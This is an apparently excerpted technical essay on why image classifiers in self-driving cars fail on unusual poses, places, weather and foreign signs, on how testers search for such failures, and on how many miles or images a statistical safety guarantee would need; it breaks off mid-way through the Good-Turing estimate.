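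A classifier has a correct answer available unless the object's class is missing from its training data. An overturned bus is still a bus, so a network fails if it refuses to classify the bus as well as if it mislabels it. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) points out that a car must estimate at least some properties of any object it has to react to.

### Familiar vehicles at strange angles

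People photograph objects from the angles they prefer. *Objaverse* (2022) points out that few people would crouch behind a television to photograph it. To measure how this affects classifiers, Alcorn and his co-authors bought detailed 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet's list, 20 of them vehicles and the rest street items such as traffic lights. They rendered each object on a plain background and ran Inception-v3, a successor of GoogLeNet, on the images.

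The network correctly named 83% of the pictures showing objects from ordinary viewpoints, compared with 77% of real ImageNet photographs, so the artificial images weren't the difficulty. The team then rotated each object to random angles and varied its position in the camera's view and its distance from the camera, under three light levels. For the median object, the network was right 3.09% of the time, and lighting made little difference.

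This figure is a poor guide to error rates on the road. Random rotation turns most vehicles partly or wholly upside down, but nearly all real vehicles are upright. The network also had to choose among 1,000 classes, some of them similar. Distance mattered too, because most of the correct answers came from objects near the camera, and small, distant objects are normal on the road. *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017) reports the same effect with a robot's camera, where networks trained on ImageNet failed as a person carried the object away from the robot.

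The results on small changes are more worrying. Starting from poses that the network had classified correctly, Alcorn and colleagues varied one setting at a time. For a typical object, tilting it forward or backward by 8 degrees or shifting it sideways by two pixels could cause an error. The starting poses were random, and many probably lay near the edge of what the network recognised, so a car seen squarely from behind should tolerate larger changes. But AlexNet has also missed upright simulated cars in the middle of an ordinary road.

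The median confidence was 21% for wrong labels and 41% for right ones, so a confidence threshold would remove many errors. It would not remove all of them, because wrong answers with more than 70% confidence occurred across the whole range of poses. Those confident errors used 797 different labels, with a median of 240 per object.

Alcorn et al. also showed AlexNet 1,350 poses of each object that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them for the median object, but it gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in only 10% of its errors. YOLOv3, a newer detector trained on a different collection of photographs, misclassified 75.5%. The failure is therefore common to a generation of networks, not specific to one set of weights. Alcorn et al. suggest that the training photographs leave out uncommon poses, that the networks are fragile even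 near common ones, or both.

### New places, rooms and weather

Beery and her co-authors used wildlife cameras so that they could change the place and as little else as possible. Each camera is fixed to one spot and takes pictures when an animal triggers it, so no photographer chooses the view. They used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, trained an Inception-v3 network on ten sites, and tested it on images taken on other days at those sites and on images from nine new sites. The animals at the old and new sites belonged to the same 15 classes, in similar proportions.

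| Test | Error at known sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping the images, which removes most of the background, halved the errors. But the error rate at new sites was still more than twice the rate at known ones, so background cues can't be the whole explanation. Some errors had high confidence scores. At one new site the network labelled a bobcat "cat" in three successive images, with an average confidence of 82%, and it labelled another bobcat, in an unfamiliar pose, a raccoon with 84% confidence.

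Detecting animals transferred to new sites much better than classifying them. Beery and colleagues also trained detectors, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the animal well enough. The detectors scored about 77 out of 100 at known sites and 71 at new ones, and the gap almost disappeared when the team used the most confident image of each burst. This is encouraging for driving, since a car can brake for an obstacle without classifying it. Detection was not enough in the Tempe crash, however, because the software had detected the pedestrian but depended on her class to predict her path.

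Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet*, a test set of photographs that vary both pose and background. They paid people to photograph objects at home, and assigned each picture a random room, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations. Of the 313 kinds of object, 113 are also ImageNet classes. On these, six networks, from AlexNet to the best of 2018, were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet.

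Borji objected that many of the photographs show several objects, while the networks are meant to classify one. He drew a box around the right object in each of the 18,574 relevant images and ran six networks, again including AlexNet, on the boxed areas alone. This raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points in his own set-up. He calculated that even if the original networks gained the full 30, they would remain at least 15 points below their ImageNet results. Some of the images have wrong labels or would puzzle a person, so the effect of pose and background alone is probably somewhat smaller still. *ObjectNet* contains only household objects that people can pick up, and no cars.

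For weather and lighting, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, altered ImageNet's own photographs. Their test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions at five strengths each, including fog, snow, frost, motion blur and changes in brightness. They express each network's errors as a percentage of AlexNet's on the same corruption:

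| Images | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (actual error rate) | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| Fog (AlexNet = 100) | 100 | 66 |
| Snow (AlexNet = 100) | 100 | 78 |
| Brightness (AlexNet = 100) | 100 | 57 |
| Average of all 15 (AlexNet = 100) | 100 | 77 |

ResNet-50, a deeper network released a few years later, made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean photographs but only 23% fewer on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated how much the corruptions raised each network's error above its clean error, and that increase hardly shrank from AlexNet to ResNet. The newer networks did better in fog mainly because they were more accurate overall. The fog was artificial, however, and only roughly resembles real fog, which also makes drivers switch on their lights and leaves drops on the lens.

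### German signs, Belgian signs, Chinese signs

Traffic signs ought to transfer well, because they are flat, standardised and designed for recognition. Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition*, trained small networks on 39,209 photographs of German signs in 43 classes, and tested them on other German signs and on signs from Belgium and China. The networks were binarized, meaning that nearly all their weights are either +1 or −1. That saves memory and was meant to make later mathematical proofs easier. Four of their results:

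| Network | German | Belgian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-pixel images, 1,024 units in an added layer | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% |
| 48-pixel images, 512 units | 95.90% | 87.34% | 76.22% |
| 48-pixel images, 256 units | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |
| 48-pixel images, no added layer | 94.67% | 83.16% | 82.13% |

The network that did best on German signs made about three times as many errors on Belgian signs and five times as many on Chinese ones. These figures understate the errors it would make on real roads, because Postovan and Erașcu removed every foreign sign without a German counterpart, leaving only 23 of the 62 Belgian classes and 15 of the 58 Chinese ones. On a real road, a network with a fixed list of German signs would have to give each of the removed signs a German meaning.

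The networks also rank differently on Chinese signs. Of the last three, the one with 512 units has the best German score but is by far the worst on Chinese signs. With 1,590 Chinese test images, a difference of six or more points is too large to be sampling noise, although another training run might have come out differently.

Some of the errors have visible causes. Belgian signs for bicycle and wild-animal crossings look quite different from the German ones. The networks never recognised the Chinese sign for traffic signals, and took it for the German "general caution" sign. They also confused the Chinese 80 km/h limit with 30, 50 and 60. Postovan and Erașcu thought differences in image quality might explain this. If so, those errors come from the camera rather than the country, and the comparison can't fully separate the two.

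Ordinary convolutional networks are more accurate than binarized ones. The best result Postovan and Erașcu cite on the German test is 99.46%, above the human score of 98.84%. Such a network might lose less accuracy on other countries' signs, but its score on German signs doesn't show how much it would lose.

### Whether more data closes the gaps

Collecting the missing images can work very well for a gap that someone has identified. Alcorn and colleagues added pictures of their 30 objects in random poses to the ImageNet photographs and retrained AlexNet. Its error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven unseen objects from the same classes, however, the error fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had learned to recognize the particular objects it was trained on from many angles, but very little of this carried over to other objects of the same kind.

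Supporters of larger data sets can reasonably reply that thirty objects for thirty classes provide only one example of each, and nobody could learn from one fire truck which features all fire trucks share. Alcorn and his co-authors allow that many more 3D objects might help, but they expect networks that represent three-dimensional shape to help more.

The variety of training images seems to matter more than their number. When Beery and colleagues used a quarter, a half and then all of their images from the same ten sites, accuracy at new sites rose from 80.6% to 83.0% to 83.4%. They estimated that the network needed 10,000 examples of a species to do as well at new sites as it did with 500 at known ones, but this estimate is rough because it comes from lines fitted to widely scattered points. Adding sites didn't help much either once they had more than two, though they expected the gap between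 known and new sites to narrow with far more than ten. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposes, as a compromise, using a general animal detector everywhere and training a new species classifier for each region on a smaller number of local images. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the original images as a test of geographical change.

Extra training data for one condition may not help with another, even a similar one. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite experiments in which training on one type of blur didn't prepare a network for other types, and training on several could make it slightly worse. Barbu and colleagues found that further training on *ObjectNet*'s own images brought only small gains. They also cite evidence that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data. If so, doubling the gain from a tenfold increase in images would take a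 hundredfold increase over the original number.

In driving research, a 2025 paper by Schmidt and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and BMW defines a corner case as an image and label whose probability under the training data is close to zero. How hard or ordinary a scene seems to people therefore does not determine whether it is a corner case. Schmidt and colleagues mention an earlier catalogue that lists traffic jams as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler sold systems that worked only in traffic jams. A corner case also stops being one as soon as developers add such images to the training set.

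The definition is useful because it directs attention to what the data cover, but coverage doesn't guarantee a correct answer. AlexNet's retraining set covered fire trucks in every pose, and the network still failed on the next fire truck. Applying the definition also requires a way to estimate probability. No two camera images are identical, so every new image has a probability near zero if the definition is taken literally, and developers have to choose how much similarity is enough. Schmidt and colleagues report strong results in recognising corner cases on standard benchmarks, but recognising these cases is different from classifying them correctly. They still describe open-world driving as a major challenge, and say current systems depend on particular weather, road types and mapped areas. The robotaxi record of 2026 fits that judgment. Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after software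 updates meant to prevent it, though the public reports don't show whether missing training data was the cause.

Car makers have an advantage over the researchers in the size of their fleets. At 30 images a second, a million cars driving an hour a day record about 108 billion images daily. A sight that occurs in one image in a billion would appear in about a hundred of them, perhaps all from a single encounter lasting a few seconds. Finding and labeling those images is hard. A search for low-confidence classifications will miss the sofa that the network classifies as a car with 84% confidence. If the driver brakes suddenly, engineers know which moment to review, but if the car passes the object without incident, nobody has a reason to look at the recording.

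## Why confusions cannot be listed, and how testers search for them

A fleet can record a rare confusion only after one of its cars has met it. Developers could find and fix dangerous confusions before the cars went on sale if they had a complete list to test the classifier against, but nobody has such a list, and there are good reasons to think nobody can write one.

### Obstacles to a complete list

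Listing errors requires a rule for what counts as an error. For a program that sorts numbers, the rule fits on one line, but no formula defines "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Pedestrians include a child in a dinosaur costume, a man half hidden behind a van and a woman pushing a bicycle. A formula that got all of them right would itself be the perfect classifier developers are looking for. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) considers it infeasible to write a specification for a self-driving car by hand, because it would have to reproduce the logic of a human driver. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) reports that researchers don't agree on a formal definition of correctness for such neural networks. Developers use labeled images instead, but each label gives the right answer only for its own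 image.

Checking every possible image is hopeless. Dreossi and colleagues consider a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images is

256^(1000 × 600 × 3) = 256^1,800,000

which has more than 4.3 million digits. This overstates the difficulty, since nearly all of these images are noise that no road will ever produce, and the rest include vast numbers of near-copies. A useful list would contain situations instead.

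The number of possible situations also multiplies with each factor a tester varies. Suppose a tester describes a scene by ten factors: the type of vehicle ahead, its colour, distance, sideways position and angle, the light, the weather, the road surface, the background, and dirt on the lens. If each factor has five possible values, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At the 2,800 images per second that NVIDIA gave for its DRIVE PX 2, AlexNet could classify one still image of each combination in about an hour, once someone had produced the images. Testing whether the car brakes in each situation would take about six years if each trial required 20 seconds of driving. With twenty such factors, classifying even the still images would take more than a thousand years.

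Software testers often deal with this by pairwise coverage. They choose a small set of tests in which every value of each factor occurs at least once with every value of each other factor. Ten factors with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, so at least 25 tests are necessary, and a standard construction uses 81. This takes far fewer tests than trying every combination of all ten factors, and it finds any failure that depends on only two of the listed values.

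A pairwise test set can miss failures that need three conditions at once. Suppose a classifier overlooks a car only when the scene is dark, the car is 40 m away and it stands in the middle of the road. A pairwise set will contain each pair of these conditions, but perhaps no scene with all three. 81 tests can contain at most 65% of the 15,000 three-way combinations, and at most 13% of the four-way combinations. Waymo listed four conditions that had to coincide for its car to hit the utility pole in Phoenix.

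Five values per factor is also a coarse grid. Five viewing angles around a car are 72 degrees apart, but Alcorn and colleagues found that a tilt of 8 degrees could cause an error.

Finally, the tester may not know which factors matter. Nobody listing weather and lighting would think of Waymo's missing map edge or low damage score. Schmidt and colleagues similarly object that writing a list of example scenarios requires exact assumptions about an open world. The safety standard ISO 21448 has a category called "unknown hazardous scenarios" for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of.

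A program can find some of the missing factors, including ones that nobody has named. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a second network learns a small set of features that distinguish the images, and testers then measure how many combinations of those features their tests include. The method will still miss any factor that never varies in the second network's training images.

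### An emergency brake and 1,000 pictures

Without a list, testers can still search for failures. Falsification is a systematic search for an input that violates a specification. Dreossi and colleagues applied it to a simulated emergency-braking system, and they avoided having to define "car" in pixels by specifying what must happen on the road. Their specification was

G(¬(dist(t) ≤ 0))

where dist(t) is the distance to the obstacle at time t and G means "at all times". In other words, the car must never hit the obstacle, which a simulator can check.

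In their model, radars measure the distance to obstacles up to 30 m away. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and an image classifier. If the classifier reports an obstacle, the system warns the driver, and it brakes if the driver doesn't. When it can no longer avoid a crash, it brakes fully to reduce the damage. The obstacle is a stationary car, and the simulated car starts up to 60 m away from it at up to 40 mph. The camera image can in principle be any picture of 1000 by 600 pixels.

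To avoid searching all those pictures, the team first replaced the classifier with two imaginary ones. The optimistic version always gives the right answer, and the pessimistic version always gives the wrong one. For each starting speed and distance, comparing the two leads to one of three conclusions:

- If the car crashes even with the optimistic version, a better classifier wouldn't help.
- If it stays safe even with the pessimistic version, the classifier's errors don't matter.
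- If it stays safe with the optimistic version and crashes with the pessimistic one, the outcome depends on the classifier.

Dreossi and his co-authors call the last group of starting points the region of uncertainty. They needed to test the real classifier only on pictures from this region.

They made the pictures from images of a car on a two-lane desert highway and varied the car's sideways position, its distance, and the brightness. Each of these ran from 0 to 1, so every picture corresponded to a point in a cube. At (0, 0, 0) the car was on the left, close and in dim light, and at (1, 1, 1) it was on the right, far away and in bright light. The team sampled 1,000 points with a formula that spreads them more evenly than chance would. The i-th of m points is

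(i/m, {iα₁}, {iα₂})

where α₁ and α₂ are irrational numbers and the braces mean "keep only the part after the decimal point".

They ran AlexNet and Inception-v3, both trained on ImageNet, on all 1,000 pictures. From the results they interpolated a map that predicted, for any point in the cube, whether the network would recognise the car. On 300 random test pictures, the map was wrong 8.7% of the time for AlexNet and 17.3% for Inception-v3, so it could only guide the search.

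AlexNet tended to recognise cars in either lane and miss those in the middle of the road. The team suggested that the training data had too few pictures of cars there, but they didn't check this. They then picked starting points in the region of uncertainty, paired them with pictures that AlexNet misclassified, and ran the full simulation. The score in the last column is positive if the car stays clear of the obstacle and negative if it collides.

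| Speed (mph) | Distance (m) | Obstacle's sideways position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | middle (0.5) | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | middle (0.5) | −23.86 |
| 27 | 45 | right (1.0) | 9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | middle (0.5) | −24.38 |
| 31 | 56 | left (0.0) | 12.41 |

At 27 and 31 mph, changing only the sideways position decided whether the car crashed. Other misread pictures caused no collision, for example at 24 mph and 35 m or at 28 mph and 50 m. Nobody could have told the harmful errors from the harmless ones by looking at the classifier alone.

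Inception-v3 recognised more of the cars but made one isolated error among correct answers, when the obstacle was 4.88 m away. The error had no effect because the system doesn't use the camera at that distance. From there, the simulated car crashed at starting speeds from 4 to 40 mph, the same range as with a perfect classifier.

That last result is a reason for caution about the collisions. A real car at 4 mph stops in well under a metre. At 25 mph it needs about 8 m with firm braking, and the radars would have picked up the obstacle at 30 m. The simulated system must have braked late or gently, so it depended more on early warnings from the camera than a good system would. The study shows how a search can link a particular confusion to a crash, but not that a production car would have crashed.

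In a second experiment, the team trained a small convolutional network to tell "cow" from "not cow" and connected it to the brakes of a car in a driving simulator. The network classified 95% of the validation images correctly. The team varied the cow's position by up to 4 m to either side, its rotation, and the amount of red in the image. The search found a cluster of errors and one isolated error, and most of the misclassified images led to collisions when the team drove the car at the cow.

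### Coverage-guided testing

Dreossi and colleagues knew the right answer for each picture because they had placed the obstacle themselves. Testers who start from unlabelled photographs need another way to recognise an error. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) compared networks with each other. Their program takes a photograph on which several networks trained for the same task agree, then alters it step by step until one of them gives a different answer. At each step, it calculates which pixel changes would lower one network's score for the original answer while keeping the others' high. To keep the pictures plausible, the researchers restricted the program to changing the lighting or adding black rectangles that imitate an obstruction or dirt on the lens.

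From 2,000 starting images, the program found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each of three networks that steer cars rather than classify images. One of them used the design of Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA. That network correctly output a left turn for a photograph of a bend, but output a right turn, into a guardrail, for a slightly darker version.

A disagreement doesn't show which network is wrong. More seriously, the method can't find mistakes that all the networks share. If three detectors all miss an overturned bus, their outputs match, so the method doesn't flag the error.

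The program also tried to increase neuron coverage, a measure that Pei and colleagues introduced. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons, or computing units, whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where developers check which lines of code their tests have run. That check is useless for a network, because ten random images ran all the code of the driving networks but activated fewer than 4% of their neurons at a threshold of 0.75. Pei and colleagues hoped that activating the rest would expose rules that ordinary images never trigger, such as one that classifies a face with a red nose as a car.

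But testers can reach full coverage long before they have found all the errors, so full coverage doesn't show that no rare confusions remain. Starting from twelve photographs, the program reached 100% coverage of each driving network in 10 to 12 seconds, not counting the fully connected layers, whose neurons were very hard to activate.

Tian and colleagues used neuron coverage to guide a different kind of test. They altered a photograph in a way that shouldn't change the right response, for example by adding fog, and counted an error if the steering angle changed too much. A rule that links the outputs for two related inputs in this way is called a metamorphic relation. Testers using one don't have to specify good steering, but someone has to choose how large a change in angle counts as an error. With the strictest setting, fog alone produced 9,018 errors in three networks from a public self-driving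 contest, and with the most lenient it produced 2,801. The main reported total, 6,339 errors for all kinds of change, comes from a setting in between, and 4,112 of those errors came from one network in fog. The team checked the errors by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms.

When the team retrained one network with some of the altered pictures, its mean squared error on other foggy pictures fell from 0.18 to 0.10. The team acknowledged that their changes were not exhaustive, that the artificial rain and fog might not match real weather, and that the method gave no theoretical guarantees. According to the survey *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), a successor called DeepRoad used a generative network to produce more convincing rain and snow, because simple filters can't reproduce complex weather.

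Later experiments cast doubt on coverage as a target. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks, including two versions of NVIDIA's steering network. Higher coverage correlated strongly with finding more errors in only 2 of 64 results, while in 33 it correlated with finding fewer. In 44, it correlated with less natural pictures. The errors came from small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels, so the result may not carry over to strange objects or angles. Harel-Canada and colleagues advise against generating tests just to increase coverage, though they don't call it useless.

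*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the errors credited to high coverage in earlier tests probably came from the search for misleading pictures that ran alongside it. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also discusses evidence that searching for errors directly finds more of them than trying to increase coverage does.

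Newer measures also have problems. Kim and colleagues examined one from 2023 that measures how widely neurons' outputs vary. If a neuron outputs +10 on one test and −10 on another, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so coverage falls despite the extra testing. The measure's developers proposed counting only tests that raise the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.4%. The measure also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

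### Scenes written as programs

Altering photographs doesn't give a tester much control over the scene. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Scenic*, developed a programming language for describing scenes. One line of it reads:

`Car offset by (-10, 10) @ (20, 40)`

This places a car at a random point 20 to 40 m ahead of the camera and up to 10 m to either side. By default the car faces along the road. A whole program describes a distribution of scenes, and the software draws as many examples from it as the tester wants, discarding any that break the stated conditions. Testers can therefore produce rare situations as easily as common ones, provided someone has thought of them.

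The team used the video game Grand Theft Auto V to turn the scenes into pictures. They trained squeezeDet, a convolutional car detector from the AlexNet era, on 4,000 general road scenes from the game and tested it under particular conditions:

| Test scenes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| General | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Sunny, noon | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Rainy, midnight | 72.8% | 92.8% |

Precision is the share of reported cars that were real, and recall is the share of real cars that the detector found. On rainy nights, the detector reported more cars that didn't exist, which could cause needless braking, but it didn't miss more real cars than usual.

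Fremont and his co-authors also used the language to investigate a single error. The detector had reported three cars where there was one, seen from behind at a slight angle, so its precision on that picture was 33%. They wrote programs that kept most of the scene fixed and varied one aspect at a time, and generated 150 pictures for each. Changing the background raised precision only to 50.5%, while changing the car's model and colour raised it to 80.3%. Further rounds suggested that the car's closeness to the camera and the viewing angle also contributed to the error.

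They then replaced a tenth of the training pictures with new scenes of cars close to the camera. Precision on the general test rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, but recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. When they used cropped, mirrored and blurred copies of the original picture instead, precision fell to 78.7%. A failure seems more useful for identifying what kind of scenes to add than as one more training picture. All the pictures in these tests came from the same game, so the experiment doesn't show how much the detector would have improved on real roads. *Scenic* (2020), a later paper on the language, also uses it to test moving systems, where each action changes the next picture.

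### Generated scenes

A simulator can test only the weather and scenery that its developers have built in. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) used image generators to add more, aiming to cover more of the operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving system should work). Their most reliable method kept the road from the simulator's picture and repainted everything else from a text description. In 108 simulations with four lane-keeping systems, this exposed 600 failures, 20 times as many as the simulator's own conditions. With a newer driving system in a simulated city, it revealed 25 red-light violations and three collisions that earlier tests had missed.

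Errors in generated pictures can invalidate the test. For example, if the generator bends the road, a car that follows the bend may be wrongly marked as failing. Baresi and colleagues therefore compared the outline of the road before and after generation, and discarded pictures in which it had changed too much. Between 52% and 99% of the pictures were valid, depending on the method. A survey, *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), lists similar problems in other work, including invented content and abrupt changes between frames.

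By 2026, generators could produce whole drives that respond to the car's actions. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (Basant, Kar and colleagues, 2026) says its generator directly addresses rare cases that standard simulators struggle to recreate, such as unusual weather and unpredictable pedestrians. But generators also learn from recordings, so they have distribution gaps of their own. *M4World* (2026) reports that many rare objects appeared in fewer than five of the roughly 40,000 ten-second clips used to train its generator. General training didn't guarantee that the generator would draw such an object on request, so the developers trained it further for each rare object, with clips of that object making up half of the extra data. To do this, they had to know about the object and have a few recordings of it.

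Recent tests of newer driving systems have found failures that aren't visual confusions. *Fail2Drive* (2026) puts such systems into unfamiliar situations in a simulator. Several misread a printed picture of a road, and some failed to detect clearly visible obstacles. But one system's score fell by 69.5% when trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, even though it received the exact positions of all objects and didn't need to recognise anything. Another correctly perceived a vehicle in its way but still planned to continue at full speed.

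Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into 4,273 real driving scenes, in the car's path and half a second to two seconds ahead. They changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow, so any difference in the planned route must come from the object. A standard detector found the objects in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images. Yet the six driving models tested, which plan a route directly from camera images, mostly failed to avoid the objects. In the best result, for a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, 62% of the plans were unsafe. Two of the models produce written reasoning, which often mentioned the pedestrian even though the planned route did not avoid them.

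The remedy worked better than retraining AlexNet on fire trucks. After brief training on edited scenes, one of the models braked hard for hazards, including objects it had never encountered and hazards in unedited recordings. Its ordinary driving barely got worse.

### Whether a good search makes the list unnecessary

Programmers test a program without first listing its bugs. They search for failures, repair what they find and search again, and a long search without failures gives them some reason for confidence. Perhaps the same method is enough for classifiers. Results so far partly support this, since searches have found dangerous errors within seconds, and retraining on families of similar scenes has removed some of them.

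If the car stays safe even with the pessimistic classifier of Dreossi and colleagues, testers don't need to know which pictures the real one misreads. Engineers can enlarge this safe region, the range of conditions where that holds, with better brakes or longer-range radar and without changing the classifier. However, the study estimated the region's boundaries from simulated runs. Its pessimistic classifier also erred by missing a car that was there, but false reports can be dangerous too, because they can make a car brake hard on an empty motorway.

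A search that finds no failures in the region of uncertainty is weaker evidence that none exist than it may seem. If a classifier fails in a part of the three-factor cube that spans one-twentieth of the range in each direction, that part fills 1/8,000 of the cube. A test of 1,000 random points would miss it 88% of the time, and evenly spread points would do little better. With ten factors, 1,000 points are roughly enough to try every combination of two values per factor. Dreossi and colleagues say that such a search cannot be expected to prove systems of this kind correct. A mathematical proof over a perturbation set can rule out every failure inside it, but these sets are usually tiny.

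The search provides no evidence about factors it doesn't vary. The braking study varied three properties of pictures of a single car on a desert road. It didn't turn the car, add rain or put a second vehicle in front, so its results would have been the same for a classifier that fails on every car shown at an angle.

A count of failures from a search, like a list of recalls, does not give a failure rate. The 600 failures in 108 simulations came from conditions that Baresi and colleagues had chosen for their novelty. Estimating how likely a driver is to meet an untested case is a separate, statistical problem.

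Simulated images also differ from real ones. Theodoridis and colleagues built their test on real recordings because evaluating models trained on real images in a standard simulator introduces a large mismatch. A model might fail in the simulator because the scene looks artificial, or pass there and still fail when there is real rain on the lens.

Newer generators have narrowed this gap. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested a driving model on both real frames and generated versions of them. The model's decision to go or stop was the same for 99.0% of the frames, and its planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 cm. That is probably good enough for comparing driving models, but not for measuring a confusion that affects one stopped car in 100,000, because the 1% disagreement is a thousand times larger than that rate. The check also requires a real recording of each scene,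 and the rarest scenes have none. Testers can rebuild a simulated failure on a test track to find out whether it is real, but they can't rebuild the millions of scenes in which the simulation showed no failure.

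## How much evidence a statistical guarantee needs

Unlike a search for failures, a random sample of encounters can support a claim about untested encounters. The sample has to grow as the claimed miss rate shrinks, and it becomes enormous at the rates that matter for road safety.

### The rule of three

Suppose a classifier misses each stopped car with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n stopped cars without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no misses wants to claim that the miss rate is below p. The claim holds at confidence 1 − α if a classifier with a miss rate of p would have had at most a chance α of passing the same test:

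(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, so taking logarithms of both sides gives

n ≥ ln(1/α) / p

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is 2.996, so the tester needs about 3/p stopped cars without a miss. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence the number rises to 4.6/p.

A tester therefore needs about 46,000 stopped cars, with no misses, to claim with 99% confidence that a system misses fewer than 1 in 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 stopped cars. A driver who encounters two an hour would need 17 years of continuous driving to see that many.

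Each miss during the test increases the number of stopped cars needed to support the same claim. At 95% confidence, the tester needs 4.7/p stopped cars with one miss and 6.3/p with two. The tester also has to set the size of the test in advance, because someone who keeps driving until the results look good can no longer claim 95% confidence in them.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to whole cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads in about 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a trial, a self-driving car that matches this rate has p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and at 95% confidence

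n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years.

This is the cheapest claim available, because it assumes that nothing goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles for two harder ones:

| Claim at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
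| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Estimating a death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. The last row also allows a 20% chance that the test fails to detect a real improvement. If the cars were only 5% better than human drivers, showing it would take 215 billion miles.

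The death rate for human drivers fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that beat human drivers when testing began might not beat them at the end. The required mileage also depends heavily on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components, and at that level 64 million miles would be enough.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concluded that it might be impossible to measure the safety of self-driving cars accurately until a great many were on the road. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles on their own. Measuring injury or crash rates takes far fewer miles than measuring death rates, but using them as a substitute assumes that a car with few minor crashes also has few fatal ones.

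### Images are poor trials

An illustrative target for perception is one hazard per 100 million hours of driving, where a hazard is a confusion that nothing else in the car corrects in time. For comparison, human drivers averaging 25 mph would cause about one death every 3.7 million hours at the 2013 fatality rate.

At 30 images a second, the target allows one hazardous error in 1.08 × 10¹³ images, and the rule of three requires 3.2 × 10¹³ images without one. Recording that many images would take 300 million hours, or 34 years with a thousand test cars running day and night.

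Counting every frame of a recording as a separate trial produces images faster but overstates the evidence. Suppose a tester films 1,000 stopped cars, with 22 images of each, and the classifier gets all 22,000 images right. If the images were independent, the tester could claim a miss rate below 1 in 7,300. But 22 pictures of one car from nearly the same angle are close to a single observation, so the tester can only defend the claim that the classifier misses fewer than 1 in 330 cars.

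The imaginary classifier described earlier, which misses one stopped car in 100,000 in every image of that car, would pass this test 99% of the time, but the harmless one, which misses 1% of images at random, would fail immediately.

Statisticians have a standard correction for such clusters. If observations come in groups of m, and ρ measures how strongly results within a group agree (0 for not at all, 1 for completely), then n observations are worth only about

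n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With m = 22 and ρ = 0.5, the 22,000 images count as 1,900. The difficulty for rare confusions is that ρ is unknown until the classifier has failed a few times. Treating each encounter as one trial is safer but may still be too generous, since Waymo's closed-lane errors came in clusters.

### Kinds of object that nobody has recorded

The rule of three needs only a count of failures. Another estimate uses the variety of things in the sample to work out how much is missing from it. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once among N observations, the probability that the next observation belongs to a new kind is roughly

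N₁ / N

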